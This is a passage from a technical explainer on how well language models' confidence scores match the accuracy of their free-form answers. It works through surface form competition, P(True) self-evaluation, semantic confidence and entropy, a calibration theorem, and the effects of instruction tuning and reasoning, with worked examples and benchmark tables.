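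Calibration helps in choosing the threshold. If a right answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one costs $c$ points, answering pays on average when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

For $c$ = 2 the threshold is 0.67. With the original scores, 150 answers pass, of which 90 are right, so the total is 90 − 120 = −30 points. With the isotonic confidences, only the top 50 pass, of which 40 are right, so the total is 40 − 20 = 20 points. But anyone with the graded answers needed to fit the curve could also use them to find the best cut-off on the original score.

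A badly fitted curve can make decisions about which answers to accept much worse when the threshold is fixed in advance. At a threshold of 0.8, the rules Feng and colleagues chose using exact match accepted 57.4 fewer right answers per 100 than the stated confidences did, and rejected only 7.8 more wrong ones.

AUROC is an imperfect guide to coverage at a target accuracy because it weighs all pairs of right and wrong answers equally, while a strict target depends only on the most confident answers. On TriviaQA, LitCab nearly doubled coverage at 60% accuracy, although it made the most confident half of answers less accurate. Coverage also depends on the grader. If the grader rejects 20% of right answers at every level of confidence and accepts no wrong ones, measured accuracy cannot exceed 80%, so coverage at a 90% target would be zero even for a score that ranked every answer perfectly.

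## Why calibration on fixed choices does not carry over

A language model writes the letter "B" and the name "Canberra" by the same process, one token at a time. If its probabilities are calibrated for letters, it seems that they should be calibrated for names as well. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. A base model's next-token probabilities are calibrated.
2. On a lettered question, one token is the whole answer.
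3. The probability of the letter is therefore a calibrated confidence.
4. A free-form answer is only more tokens.
5. The product of its token probabilities should therefore be calibrated too.

PaLM's results already contradict the conclusion, since its raw probabilities were off by 10 to 20 percentage points on most sets of clear questions. For base models, the steps about letters are fairly well supported, but the argument weakens when the answer is no longer a letter.

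### What holds for letters

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, nearly all base models. The prompt labelled each answer option with a letter, and the model's confidence in an option was the probability it assigned to that letter. The largest models were well calibrated across all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG Bench, a large collection of tests, and even on TruthfulQA. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt.

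Müller and colleagues repeated this kind of test in 2026 on newer open models from five companies. Instruction tuning made calibration worse in most model families, often by pushing nearly all the probability onto one letter. Calibration errors were also larger on maths and expert science questions than on the factual questions of MMLU. So the third step holds best for base models on recall questions. Chat models can also fail the second step, because they often open a reply with "Certainly" or "Sure", so the first token is not a letter (*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, 2026).

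Even for base models, the third step is an observation and does not follow from the first. A model can be calibrated over all text and still be miscalibrated on one small part of it, such as the token after "Answer:", if errors elsewhere offset the error there. Calibration plausibly holds for answer letters because most texts with lettered options followed by a letter are tests with answer keys, in which the typical letter is also the correct one.

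Kadavath and colleagues did not expect the result to extend to questions without visible options. They call it crucial that the model sees the choices, because otherwise it could phrase the same answer as "Washington" or "George Washington, the first US president". Replacing one option with "none of the above" significantly reduced both accuracy and calibration. That option requires the model to weigh the listed answers against unlisted ones, which is part of answering an open question.

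### Calibrated tokens, miscalibrated answers

The chain rule multiplies token probabilities, but the product of calibrated probabilities is not always calibrated. Suppose every answer has two tokens, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5 on every question. Each token is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 10% of the time on hard ones. Half the questions are easy and half are hard, and within a question the tokens are right or wrong independently.

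Over all questions, each token is right (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 50% of the time, so each token is perfectly calibrated. The model's probability for the pair is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But the pair is right in a share of cases equal to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.9^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.1^2 = 0.41$$

The gap arises because a correct first token makes it more likely that the question is easy. After a correct first token, the question is easy with probability 0.9, so the second token is correct with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the model raised its second probability from 0.5 to 0.82 in these cases, it would assign the pair the correct probability, 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. The chain rule requires probabilities that are correct given everything before them, but calibration at each token guarantees only that they are correct on average.

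The gap also grows with length, relative to the prediction:

| Tokens in the answer | Model's probability | Share that is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

A letter is the first row, where the problem cannot occur.

The product can also be too high. Suppose half the questions have an easy first token, which the model gets right 90% of the time, and a hard second one, which it gets right 10% of the time. The other half have the reverse. Each token is again right half the time overall, so the product predicts that 25% of answers will be right, but only 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% are. Knowing that a model's tokens are calibrated is therefore not enough to tell whether its confidence in whole answers is too high or too low.

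Real models are unlikely to fail this badly, because their training penalises it. In the first example, the model's average loss is 0.69 per token, and it would fall to 0.33 if the model distinguished easy questions from hard ones. A well-trained base model should therefore learn most such differences. The example shows that the fifth step does not follow from the first, but the product need not be far off in practice. Larger errors probably come from what the product measures.

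### One answer, many strings

In the Canberra example, the right answer's total probability of 0.70 is split among three wordings, and the most probable one has 0.45. Better token probabilities would not fix this, because the split would remain even if every token probability matched the true frequencies of text.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this effect. A surface form is one particular way to write an answer, and different forms compete because their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. In one example, the question is what someone should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A model may correctly favor a bath but put most of its probability on "bathtub", which is not an option. That can leave "whirlpool bath" with less probability than "puddle".

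Holtzman and colleagues measured multiple-choice accuracy, not calibration. They did not show GPT-2 and GPT-3 the options. Instead, they scored each option as a continuation of the question and counted the highest-scoring one as the model's choice. To find out how much competition between wordings mattered, they reversed the questions in COPA, a test about causes and effects. In the original form, a model scores "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" as continuations of "The bar closed because". In the flipped form, it scores "the bar closed" after each of the two causes. The model now scores the same string each time, so no wording can take probability from another.

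In one clear example of the effect, changing "it was 3 AM" to "it was 3:30AM" lowered the log-probability from about −16 to −20, making an equally good answer about 55 times less probable. In the flipped form, the log-probability was about −12 for both. The results for the whole test are less clear. Choosing by raw probability was more accurate on the flipped questions for four of the eight models, less accurate for three and equally accurate for one. These figures only weakly support Holtzman and colleagues' conclusion that competition is the main reason raw probability does poorly.

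Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, replied with a way to bound the effect. Add up the probabilities of all the listed options. Whatever synonyms take away from them must come out of the rest, so the total loss is at most

$$1 - \sum_{\ell \in \text{options}} p(\ell \mid x)$$

If "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left for all other answers. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", "puddle" and its synonyms would total 0.45, which is still less than 0.55.

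They computed this bound for six models on three tests. Putting the options in the prompt with one solved example substantially raised the options' total probability, to nearly 100% when the options had letters. For instruction-tuned models with two solved examples, competition could have changed at most 5% of the choices. But accuracy did not always rise with the total probability. OPT 30B and one of the smaller GPT-3 models were most accurate when the prompt omitted the options, even though they then put the least probability on them. In a test on MMLU without solved examples, showing the options without the question raised their total probability from 0% to 67% on average, while accuracy stayed near chance. Adding the question then raised accuracy by about 12 points and the total probability by only 3.

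So visible options mainly tell a model how to phrase its answer, and an open question doesn't provide that help. This supports Kadavath and colleagues' explanation of why models are well calibrated when they answer with option letters. The reply therefore weakens surface form competition as an explanation for errors on multiple-choice tests, but not for low confidence in free-form answers.

Splitting probability across wordings can lower confidence by a large amount only when a string's raw probability is well below 1. If a string has a raw probability of 0.95, all the strings with its meaning have a total probability between 0.95 and 1, so splitting has lowered its confidence by at most 0.05. For a string with a probability of 0.45, the loss could be as much as 0.55. Because splitting can only lower confidence, it can't explain the overconfidence of many chat models. The direct fix is to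 add up the probabilities of the different wordings, which the next section covers.

### Questions with several right answers

Adding up the probabilities of different wordings does not help when the right answers differ in meaning. The capital of Georgia is Tbilisi if the question is about the country and Atlanta if it is about the US state. A model that has learned both facts might give each city 0.5 when the question does not specify which Georgia is meant. Another model might give Canberra and Sydney 0.5 each because it has not learned which one is the capital of Australia. The confidence is 0.5 in both cases, but the Georgia answers are always right if the grader accepts either city, while the Australia answers are wrong half the time.

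Even an unambiguous question can have several right answers. "Name a country in South America" has twelve, and a model that divided all its probability equally among them would give each about 0.08. Test writers avoid this problem on multiple-choice questions by listing only one right option. With free-form answers, the calibration of the score depends on how many right answers each question has and how many of them the grader accepts.

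This may partly explain why Cole and colleagues found PaLM's raw probability far too low on ambiguous questions. Nikas and colleagues looked for a signal of ambiguity inside the network by computing the average difference between its activations for ambiguous sentences and for clearer rewrites of the same sentences. They then trained models on question answering with a penalty on changes to the activations in any direction other than that of the average difference.

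For Llama 3.3 70B on AmbigQA, this penalty reduced the calibration error of length-normalised probability from 0.543 to 0.090. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 0.127, and the same penalty with random directions reduced it to 0.136. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on similar questions, and the ambiguity signal added a smaller amount. The signal made almost no difference to a combined measure of calibration and usefulness for decisions (0.778 against 0.777). Nikas and colleagues caution that the directions may not represent ambiguity itself.

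### Common strings and rare ones

A string can also have a high probability simply because people write it often. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of two parts:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log p(y) + \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the string's probability without the question, and the right-hand term measures how much the question raises it. Suppose two questions each make their correct answer 100 times more probable. A common name that starts at 0.005 would rise to 0.5, while a rare name that starts at 0.0005 would rise to 0.05. The questions support both answers equally, but the raw probabilities differ by a factor of ten.

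Holtzman and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 chooses correctly between "USA" and "Canada", but gives "Canada" the higher probability when "U.S. of A." replaces "USA". They add that uninformative replies such as "I don't know" often score highly too. The candidates on a lettered question are "A", "B", "C" and "D", which are about equally common, although models favor some letters over others.

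An obvious repair is to remove the first part. Holtzman and colleagues score an answer by

$$\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

where $x_{\text{domain}}$ is a short prompt for the same kind of text without the question, such as "the answer is:". They include this prompt because the probability of a string with no context at all proved very erratic. The table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on six of their 16 tests.

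| Test | Raw | Length-normalised | Corrected for frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| COPA | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 40.2% | 43.2% | 45.5% |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

The corrected score was best or tied for best on 10 of the 16 tests, and usually on a larger share of them for smaller models. It did worst where a string's own probability helps identify the right answer. Many right answers in ARC-Easy, for instance, are stock phrases from science lessons, and the correction removes the advantage they get from being common.

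Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the correction always improved accuracy when the models did not see the options. It generally reduced accuracy for the two strongest models, text-davinci-003 and Flan-T5, which did best when they saw the options. They also show that it introduces a bias of its own. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)} = \frac{p(x \mid y)}{p(x)}$$

so the score is high if the answer makes the question probable. "Sydney" is the answer to a great many questions, which makes any one of them less probable given "Sydney". Its score therefore suffers even on the question of which Australian city hosted the 2000 Olympics, where it is right.

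A more basic problem with using the corrected score as a confidence is that it is not a probability. Suppose that without the question the model gives "Canberra" 0.005 and "Sydney" 0.02. The corrected scores are 0.45/0.005 = 90 and 0.25/0.02 = 12.5. The correction widens Canberra's lead from a factor of 1.8 to 7.2, but neither score is the probability that the answer is right. Dividing each score by the total over all possible strings would produce a distribution, but Wiegreffe and colleagues consider that this would take far too much computation and be unreliable, since models are poorly calibrated on very improbable strings. The correction also doesn't add the probability of "Canberra, Australia" to that of "Canberra", so it addresses the competition between wordings only indirectly.

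Graded examples can supply the missing scale. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) take the length-normalised log-probability of an answer, subtract its log-probability after a prompt with no content, and turn the result into a probability using a curve fitted to graded examples. They mainly compare ways to combine the confidences of two models, and those comparisons do not show how much the subtraction contributes. The tasks also have fixed labels, such as yes and no, and string frequency is easier to correct among fixed labels than among names that the model chooses itself.

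### The shape of the distribution

Flores and colleagues approached the problem of several valid answers without trying to find out which strings are valid. They reason that a confident model separates good strings from mediocre ones, however many good ones there are. The sum of squares described in the section on candidate lists is one measure of this. They also tested the ratio between the probability of the top string and that of the string in place $k$:

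$$\frac{p(y^{(1)} \mid x)}{p(y^{(k)} \mid x)}$$

In the Canberra example, the ratio of the first string's probability to the second's is 0.45/0.25 = 1.8, and its ratio to the fifth's is 0.45/0.025 = 18. If $k$ is larger than the number of good strings, having several good answers does not lower the score. Flores and colleagues chose $k$ on separate examples. Small values of $k$ worked best for questions and larger ones for most translation and summary sets, which fits the idea that a short question has few valid answers.

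On SQuAD, the ratio's rank correlation with answer quality was 0.505 for BART and 0.565 for Flan-T5, close to the figures for the sum of squares. On HotpotQA, it was 0.249 for BART and 0.360 for Flan-T5, the latter well below the sum of squares at 0.451. For BART, both scores clearly outperformed the average token log-probability, but they had less of an advantage over a stronger baseline that averages uncertainty over ten runs, each with random parts of the network switched off. On HotpotQA, this baseline reached 0.242 for BART and 0.367 for Flan-T5, and only the sum of squares with Flan-T5 was clearly better.

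In examples from SQuAD, the new scores stayed high when several of the top strings were valid, while the average log-probability fell. But these new scores depend only on the strings' probabilities, not on what the strings mean. If the second string in the Canberra example were "Canberra, Australia" instead of "Sydney", with the same probability of 0.25, neither score would change. A model that splits its probability between a right answer and a wrong one can therefore get the same scores as a model that splits it between two wordings of one answer. Flores and colleagues also found high-confidence translations that got key terms wrong.

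### Turning the answer back into a choice

Since calibration holds for lettered choices, another fix is to turn the free-form answer into a lettered question. Kadavath and colleagues have the model write an answer, then show it that answer and ask whether it is (A) true or (B) false. They use the probability of "A" as the confidence and call it P(True).

This avoids each of the problems above, at least in principle. The confidence is again the probability of one token, so no probabilities are multiplied together. "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" can both get 0.9 because their scores no longer come from one shared distribution, and so can "Tbilisi" and "Atlanta". How often people write the name has no direct effect on the score. However, the method requires a second run of the model, and the result is a separate judgment about the answer rather than its likelihood.

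Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on TriviaQA, arithmetic, maths problems, programming and predicting the last word of a passage. The judgments were well calibrated when the prompt included solved examples, and less so when it didn't. Adding more examples mainly improved calibration, not ranking. Larger models judged better, although models tend to overestimate the plausibility of their own answers. Showing the model several of its other sampled answers before it judged one also helped.

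Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, compared this with a choice among candidates. They drew four answers per question and removed duplicates. In one version the model picks the best answer by letter, and in another it judges each answer with yes or no. A third version picks by letter and then uses the yes-or-no probability of the winner as its confidence. The choice by letter has two weaknesses:

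- Several candidates may be right, and then they split the probability among them, just as wordings do in free-form answers.
- All the candidates may be wrong, and then the model still has to choose one, which makes it look overconfident.

To address the second weakness, they added "none of the above" to the list and treated a high probability for it as a sign that the chosen answer was wrong.

The table gives their results on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA for PaLM 2 Large and for text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. A model trained on human verdicts graded the answers. Each score was also used to choose which sampled answer to give, so the accuracies differ. Two rows lack figures for GPT-3 because OpenAI's interface did not provide the necessary probabilities.

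| Score | Accuracy, PaLM 2 | AUROC, PaLM 2 | Accuracy, GPT-3 | AUROC, GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 48.2% | 0.398 | 67.2% | 0.405 |
| Length-normalised probability | 52.8% | 0.501 | 67.2% | 0.421 |
| Choice by letter | 58.3% | 0.532 | 72.2% | 0.480 |
| Choice by letter, with "none of the above" | 58.1% | 0.726 | – | – |
| Yes or no | 59.1% | 0.738 | 67.8% | 0.485 |
| Yes or no, other candidates visible | 59.0% | 0.688 | 68.5% | 0.514 |
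| Choice, then yes or no | 58.3% | 0.738 | 72.2% | 0.517 |
| Choice, then yes or no, with "none of the above" | 58.1% | 0.753 | – | – |

Raw probability did worse than chance for both models, which is less surprising given that the questions invite popular misconceptions. The example answer in the prompt was also a full sentence, so length and wording affect the probability more than they do for trivia answers of a word or two.

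For PaLM 2, asking a yes-or-no question raised the AUROC from 0.398 to 0.738. Having the model choose by letter ranked answers hardly better than chance until Ren and colleagues added "none of the above". The same option hurt the models of Kadavath and colleagues, but the results are compatible because the studies used it differently. Kadavath and colleagues replaced a listed answer with it and measured how well the models then chose, while Ren and colleagues never allowed it to be selected and used only its probability, as a warning. The two studies do disagree about whether showing the other candidates helps. Doing so lowered PaLM 2's AUROC from 0.738 to 0.688.

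The gains for GPT-3 were much smaller, and its best AUROC was 0.517, about the same as guessing. On summaries of Reddit posts, the best self-evaluation score for PaLM 2 reached an AUROC of 0.552, against 0.532 for length-normalised probability. Turning an answer into a choice therefore does not guarantee a useful confidence score. Ren and colleagues did not measure ECE, because several of their scores are not probabilities, so only Kadavath and colleagues provide evidence here that turning an answer into a choice restores the calibration seen with answer letters.

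That evidence comes from base models with solved examples in the prompt. Müller and colleagues studied long scientific answers and found that many instruction-tuned and reasoning models gave P(True) close to 1 whether or not the answer was right. They suggest this happens because the models put nearly all the probability on one letter, as they had seen on multiple-choice questions.

P(True) does better on short factual answers. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of confidence on four sets of open questions, using nine instruction-tuned models that included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. P(True) had the highest average AUROC, ahead of length-normalised probability. The type of answer may explain the difference from Müller and colleagues' result, since a single fact is easier to check than a page of reasoning.

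However, P(True) also depended heavily on the prompt. Xia and colleagues asked for each answer using ten instructions with the same meaning, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". For one GPT-4o answer about a children's television series, P(True) ranged from 0.38 to 1.00 across the instructions, while the length-normalised probability ranged from 0.80 to 1.00. A system that withheld answers with P(True) below 0.5 would give or withhold this answer depending only on which instruction it used.

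## Adding up the wordings of one answer

If a model splits the probability of one answer among several wordings, the direct repair is to add the parts together. Semantic confidence is the total probability of all strings that express the model's most likely answer. In the Canberra example, three strings name Canberra and two name Sydney:

| Answer | Probabilities of its strings | Total |
|---|---|---|
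| Canberra | 0.45 + 0.15 + 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Sydney | 0.25 + 0.025 | 0.275 |
| anything else | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The semantic confidence is 0.70, while the most probable single string has a probability of only 0.45. A change of style that only shifts probability between wordings of the same answer does not affect the total.

For a general definition, let $B(x,z)$ be the answer that string $z$ expresses in reply to question $x$, so that "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" have the same $B$. The probability of answer $k$ and the semantic confidence $c$ are then

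$$\pi(k \mid x) = \sum_{z:\,B(x,z)=k} p(z \mid x), \qquad c(x) = \max_k \pi(k \mid x)$$

This notation follows *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), which develops a theory of when semantic confidence is calibrated and tests it on dozens of models.

### Estimating the total from samples

Nobody can list every string that names Canberra, so in practice one draws many answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and uses the largest group's share as the confidence. If the true probability of naming Canberra is 0.70, about 35 of 50 samples would name it. The standard error of the share is 0.06 with 50 samples and 0.14 with ten. Probable strings come up more often in the samples, so the method does not need token probabilities and also works with commercial models that do not reveal them.

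Researchers group the answers in several ways. Lamb and colleagues use a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and treat two answers as equivalent if each follows from the other. Nakkiran and colleagues have a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 reduce each sentence to a short standard form, then ask it whether the forms that still differ give the same answer. For maths problems, they compare only the final numbers or formulas. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) represents each answer as a list of numbers. The first ungrouped answer starts a group, all ungrouped answers with similar enough lists join it, and the process repeats until none are left.

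The largest share in a sample is biased upward, as Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) show in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*. If two answers each have a true probability of 0.5, one usually leads by luck, and its share averages 0.62 with ten samples and 0.56 with 50. They correct this by choosing the answer from half of the samples and measuring its share in the other half. When the two answers are equally likely, this share averages exactly 0.5. When their probabilities are close but unequal, the estimate is biased downward, because the answer chosen from the first half is sometimes not the model's most likely one.

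The choice made little difference in their tests of five commercial models on three question sets. The split version had the lower ECE in all 15 cases, but by at most 0.02. These models were overconfident, so a method that lowers confidence should look slightly better.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic confidence is closely related to semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues popularised in 2024. Semantic entropy also groups sampled answers by meaning, but it measures how widely the probability is spread over all the groups:

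$$H = -\sum_k \pi(k \mid x) \log \pi(k \mid x)$$

It is 0 when all the samples agree and rises as they disagree more. In the Canberra example, the entropy is 1.41 over the six rows of strings and 0.70 over the three groups, so about half of the original entropy was uncertainty about wording. The semantic confidence is also 0.70, but this is a coincidence.

Semantic confidence depends only on the probability of the top answer, while entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. Suppose one question has two possible answers with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and another has a leading answer with 0.60 and eight others with 0.05 each. The second question has higher semantic confidence, but also higher entropy, at 1.50 against 0.69. If semantic confidence is calibrated, the top answer to the second question is more likely to be right, even though it ranks as less certain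 by entropy. Entropy can also exceed 1, so using it as a probability requires a conversion.

Some versions weight the samples by likelihood instead of counting them. Lamb and colleagues describe one that adds up the length-normalised probabilities of the samples in each group and divides by the total for all groups. With many samples from the Canberra distribution, excluding "anything else", this gives Canberra 0.76, compared with 0.72 from counting. The weighted score is higher because probable strings count twice, by appearing more often and by having a larger weight. It therefore no longer estimates the model's total probability for Canberra.

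### What the theorem proves

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that the training loss indirectly calibrates a base model's grouped probabilities, even though training involves no grouping by meaning. They reason that a miscalibrated model could lower its loss by a simple adjustment.

Suppose that on all questions where a model has a semantic confidence of 0.70, its top answer is right only 60% of the time. The model would do better if it multiplied the probability of every string expressing its top answer by 0.643 and then rescaled all the probabilities to add up to 1. The top answer would then have

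$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.643}{0.70 \times 0.643 + 0.30} = 0.60$$

The strings for the top answer keep their proportions to one another, and so do all the other strings. Only the split between the two sets changes, so it is enough to compare the loss on that split:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{before:}\quad & -0.6 \ln 0.70 - 0.4 \ln 0.30 = 0.696 \\
\text{after:}\quad & -0.6 \ln 0.60 - 0.4 \ln 0.40 = 0.673
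\end{aligned}$$

The theorem covers all adjustments of this type, which multiply the probability of the strings for the top answer by a factor $e^{\tau(c)}$, where $\tau$ can be any function of the semantic confidence $c$ with values between −1 and 1. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that semantic confidence is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no such adjustment lowers the expected loss on that set. A second theorem, for models that are only approximately calibrated, implies that when the calibration error is 0.10, some adjustment lowers the loss by at least 0.02, which is consistent with the 0.023 in the example.

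The proof works for any grouping, including one that treats every string as a separate answer. The confidence is then the raw probability of the most likely string, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference string exactly. Raw probability could therefore be calibrated as the chance of matching the reference wording but be far too low as the chance that the answer is right.

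The theorem applies only to the top answer, so second-place answers with a probability of 0.275, like Sydney in the example, may not be right 27.5% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect calibration for every answer at once, because the corresponding family of adjustments is too large for a model to learn.

### What remains conjecture

The theorem alone does not show that any actual model is calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues need two further steps to show that, which they support with partial results and experiments.

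The first is an assumption that pretraining has already found any easily learned adjustment that would lower the model's loss. Błasiok and colleagues had proved a related result for families of neural networks, but it does not cover the training of an actual language model. The assumption is weaker than assuming the model has reached the lowest possible loss, but the model must still be close to optimal on each question set separately, not just on its training text as a whole.

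The other step concerns which adjustments are easy to learn. A language model has to carry out an adjustment to whole answers through its next-token probabilities. Let $g$ be the probability that the reply will end up expressing the top answer if the model writes a given token next. The adjusted probability of that token is proportional to

$$p(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far}) \times \bigl(1 + (e^{\tau}-1)\,g\bigr)$$

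Lowering Canberra from 0.70 to 0.60 requires these changes to the first token:

| First token | Original probability | $g$ | Factor | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.60 | 1 | 0.643 | 0.514 |
| Sydney | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 |
| It | 0.125 | 0.8 | 0.714 | 0.119 |
| something else | 0.025 | 0 | 1 | 0.033 |

After "It is", the same rule lowers the probability of "Canberra" from 0.80 to 0.72, so the new total is 0.514 + 0.119 × 0.72 = 0.60, as intended. The right reduction for "It" depends on the 80% chance that a reply starting this way will name Canberra, so the model has to estimate that chance before it writes the name.

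Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the adjusted probabilities if it has access to these values of $g$. They do not prove that a model can learn the values or that training will make use of them, so their main prediction is a conjecture. They predict that a base model will be calibrated if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how often it would give each answer. Testing this condition does not require reference answers, because the model does not need to know which answer is right.

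### Base models answering directly

Nakkiran and colleagues tested open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of TriviaQA, SimpleQA, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, which consists mostly of competition-style maths problems. Each prompt contained five solved examples, and each model gave 50 answers per question at temperature 1. The team measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE and ran more than 650 evaluations across different combinations of model, question set and answer style.

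Nearly all the base models, including models with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or phrase or in a complete sentence. More accurate models were not noticeably better calibrated, whereas calibration improved with size on the lettered multiple-choice questions studied by Kadavath and colleagues. A small model that has learned few facts can still be calibrated if its answers vary when it has not learned the relevant fact.

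In the full-sentence condition, Nakkiran and colleagues varied the sentence structure in the solved examples so that the models would phrase the same answer in many ways, which made it a demanding test of grouping. Calibration held here too, as one would expect if it depends on the total probability of an answer rather than the probability of any one wording.

Guo and colleagues, by contrast, found overconfidence in image classifiers. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to when training stops. Developers of language models stop before the loss on held-out text rises. Developers of image classifiers often keep training while the loss on new images gets worse, because accuracy is still improving. The argument that a model has no easy way left to lower its loss therefore does not apply to such classifiers.

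### After instruction tuning

The theory does not guarantee calibration for models trained by reinforcement learning or on preferences, since these methods do not minimise the loss in the theorem. In the experiments, many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

Comparing three Mistral 7B models helps to separate the effects of the training stages. The first was the base model. The second had supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example replies with the same loss as pretraining. The third had supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the preferred reply in each pair. The preference-tuned model was clearly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, but the models come from only one family, and the last stage changed the training data as well as the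 loss.

Wang and colleagues also found large calibration errors in commercial models. They drew 50 answers per question from each of five models and used GPT-5.4 to group the answers. PopQA asks about people and things that are often obscure, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains expert-level questions from many fields. The table gives accuracy and the ECE when the largest group's share of the answers is used as the confidence.

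| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | PopQA accuracy | PopQA ECE | HLE accuracy | HLE ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.198 | 39.9% | 0.272 | 10.1% | 0.470 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.353 | 50.5% | 0.397 | 20.5% | 0.457 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 0.181 | 50.8% | 0.313 | 15.1% | 0.536 |
| Grok 4.20, no reasoning | 22.9% | 0.365 | 40.9% | 0.313 | 6.9% | 0.598 |
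| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 0.522 | 38.9% | 0.480 | 5.3% | 0.687 |

On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average confidence of 0.835 and an accuracy of 0.482. The difference equals its ECE, so its confidence must have been too high across practically the whole range. These models often repeated the same wrong answer. Grouping by meaning corrects for the split between wordings, but not for repeated errors.

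Even so, semantic confidence was usually better calibrated than the confidence the models stated in words. In 12 of the 15 cases, the version that splits the samples in half had the lower ECE. The exceptions were Claude on SimpleQA and PopQA and Mistral Large on PopQA, where the sampled answers agreed with each other far more often than they were correct.

Fitting a single temperature can partly correct poorly calibrated semantic confidence. Lamb and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, drawing ten answers per question. At temperature 1, semantic confidence was poorly calibrated on TriviaQA and Natural Questions but already well calibrated on SQuAD, where the prompt includes a passage containing the answer. They then fitted one temperature for all tokens, using a separate set of questions with reference answers. This generally improved calibration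 on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and the ranking of correct answers above incorrect ones on all three datasets.

The next table shows the effect on ranking for Qwen2.5 7B. It gives the AUROC of semantic entropy, calculated from counts, when the model's answer comes from its largest group. Earlier work on semantic entropy used fixed temperatures of 0.5 and 1.

| Questions | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Fitted temperature |
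|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.766 | 0.834 | 0.853 |
| Natural Questions | 0.693 | 0.749 | 0.769 |
| SQuAD | 0.569 | 0.666 | 0.780 |

Changing the temperature changes the answers as well as the scores, so not all of this gain comes from better estimates of uncertainty. Lamb and colleagues also graded leniently, counting the model as right if any of up to four answers drawn from the largest group was correct. More flexible corrections, such as one that learns a separate temperature for each token, did less well. Lamb and colleagues think these overfit to filler words, which carry little meaning but make up much of the loss.

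Temperature affects how high semantic confidence is, as well as the ranking. For the Canberra question, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the semantic confidence from 0.70 to 0.85. The theorem applies to the model's own distribution, which corresponds to temperature 1, so a base model that is calibrated at temperature 1 will generally be overconfident at 0.5.

### When the model reasons first

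Base models were calibrated on maths problems when they answered immediately, but underconfident on the same problems when they reasoned first. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

Underconfidence can arise, for example, if a model reaches the right number in 60% of its attempts at every problem and makes a different mistake each time it fails. The most common of its 50 answers is then almost always right, but that answer's share is only about 0.60, so the semantic confidence is about 0.40 too low. The answer-span probability, by contrast, is too high.

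Such a model could lower its loss by raising the probability of all solutions that end in its most common answer. But it would have to predict that answer before writing the first word of its reasoning, and it needs the reasoning to reach the answer. This makes the adjustment hard to learn, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this explanation on Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each GSM8K problem in each of the three styles, then trained a probe, a small add-on to each model, to predict the final answers directly from the question. For reasoning, the probe had to predict the final answer without writing out the steps. The lowest loss the probe can reach is the semantic entropy of the original model's answers, so the gap between its actual loss and this minimum shows how hard the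 distribution of answers is to learn.

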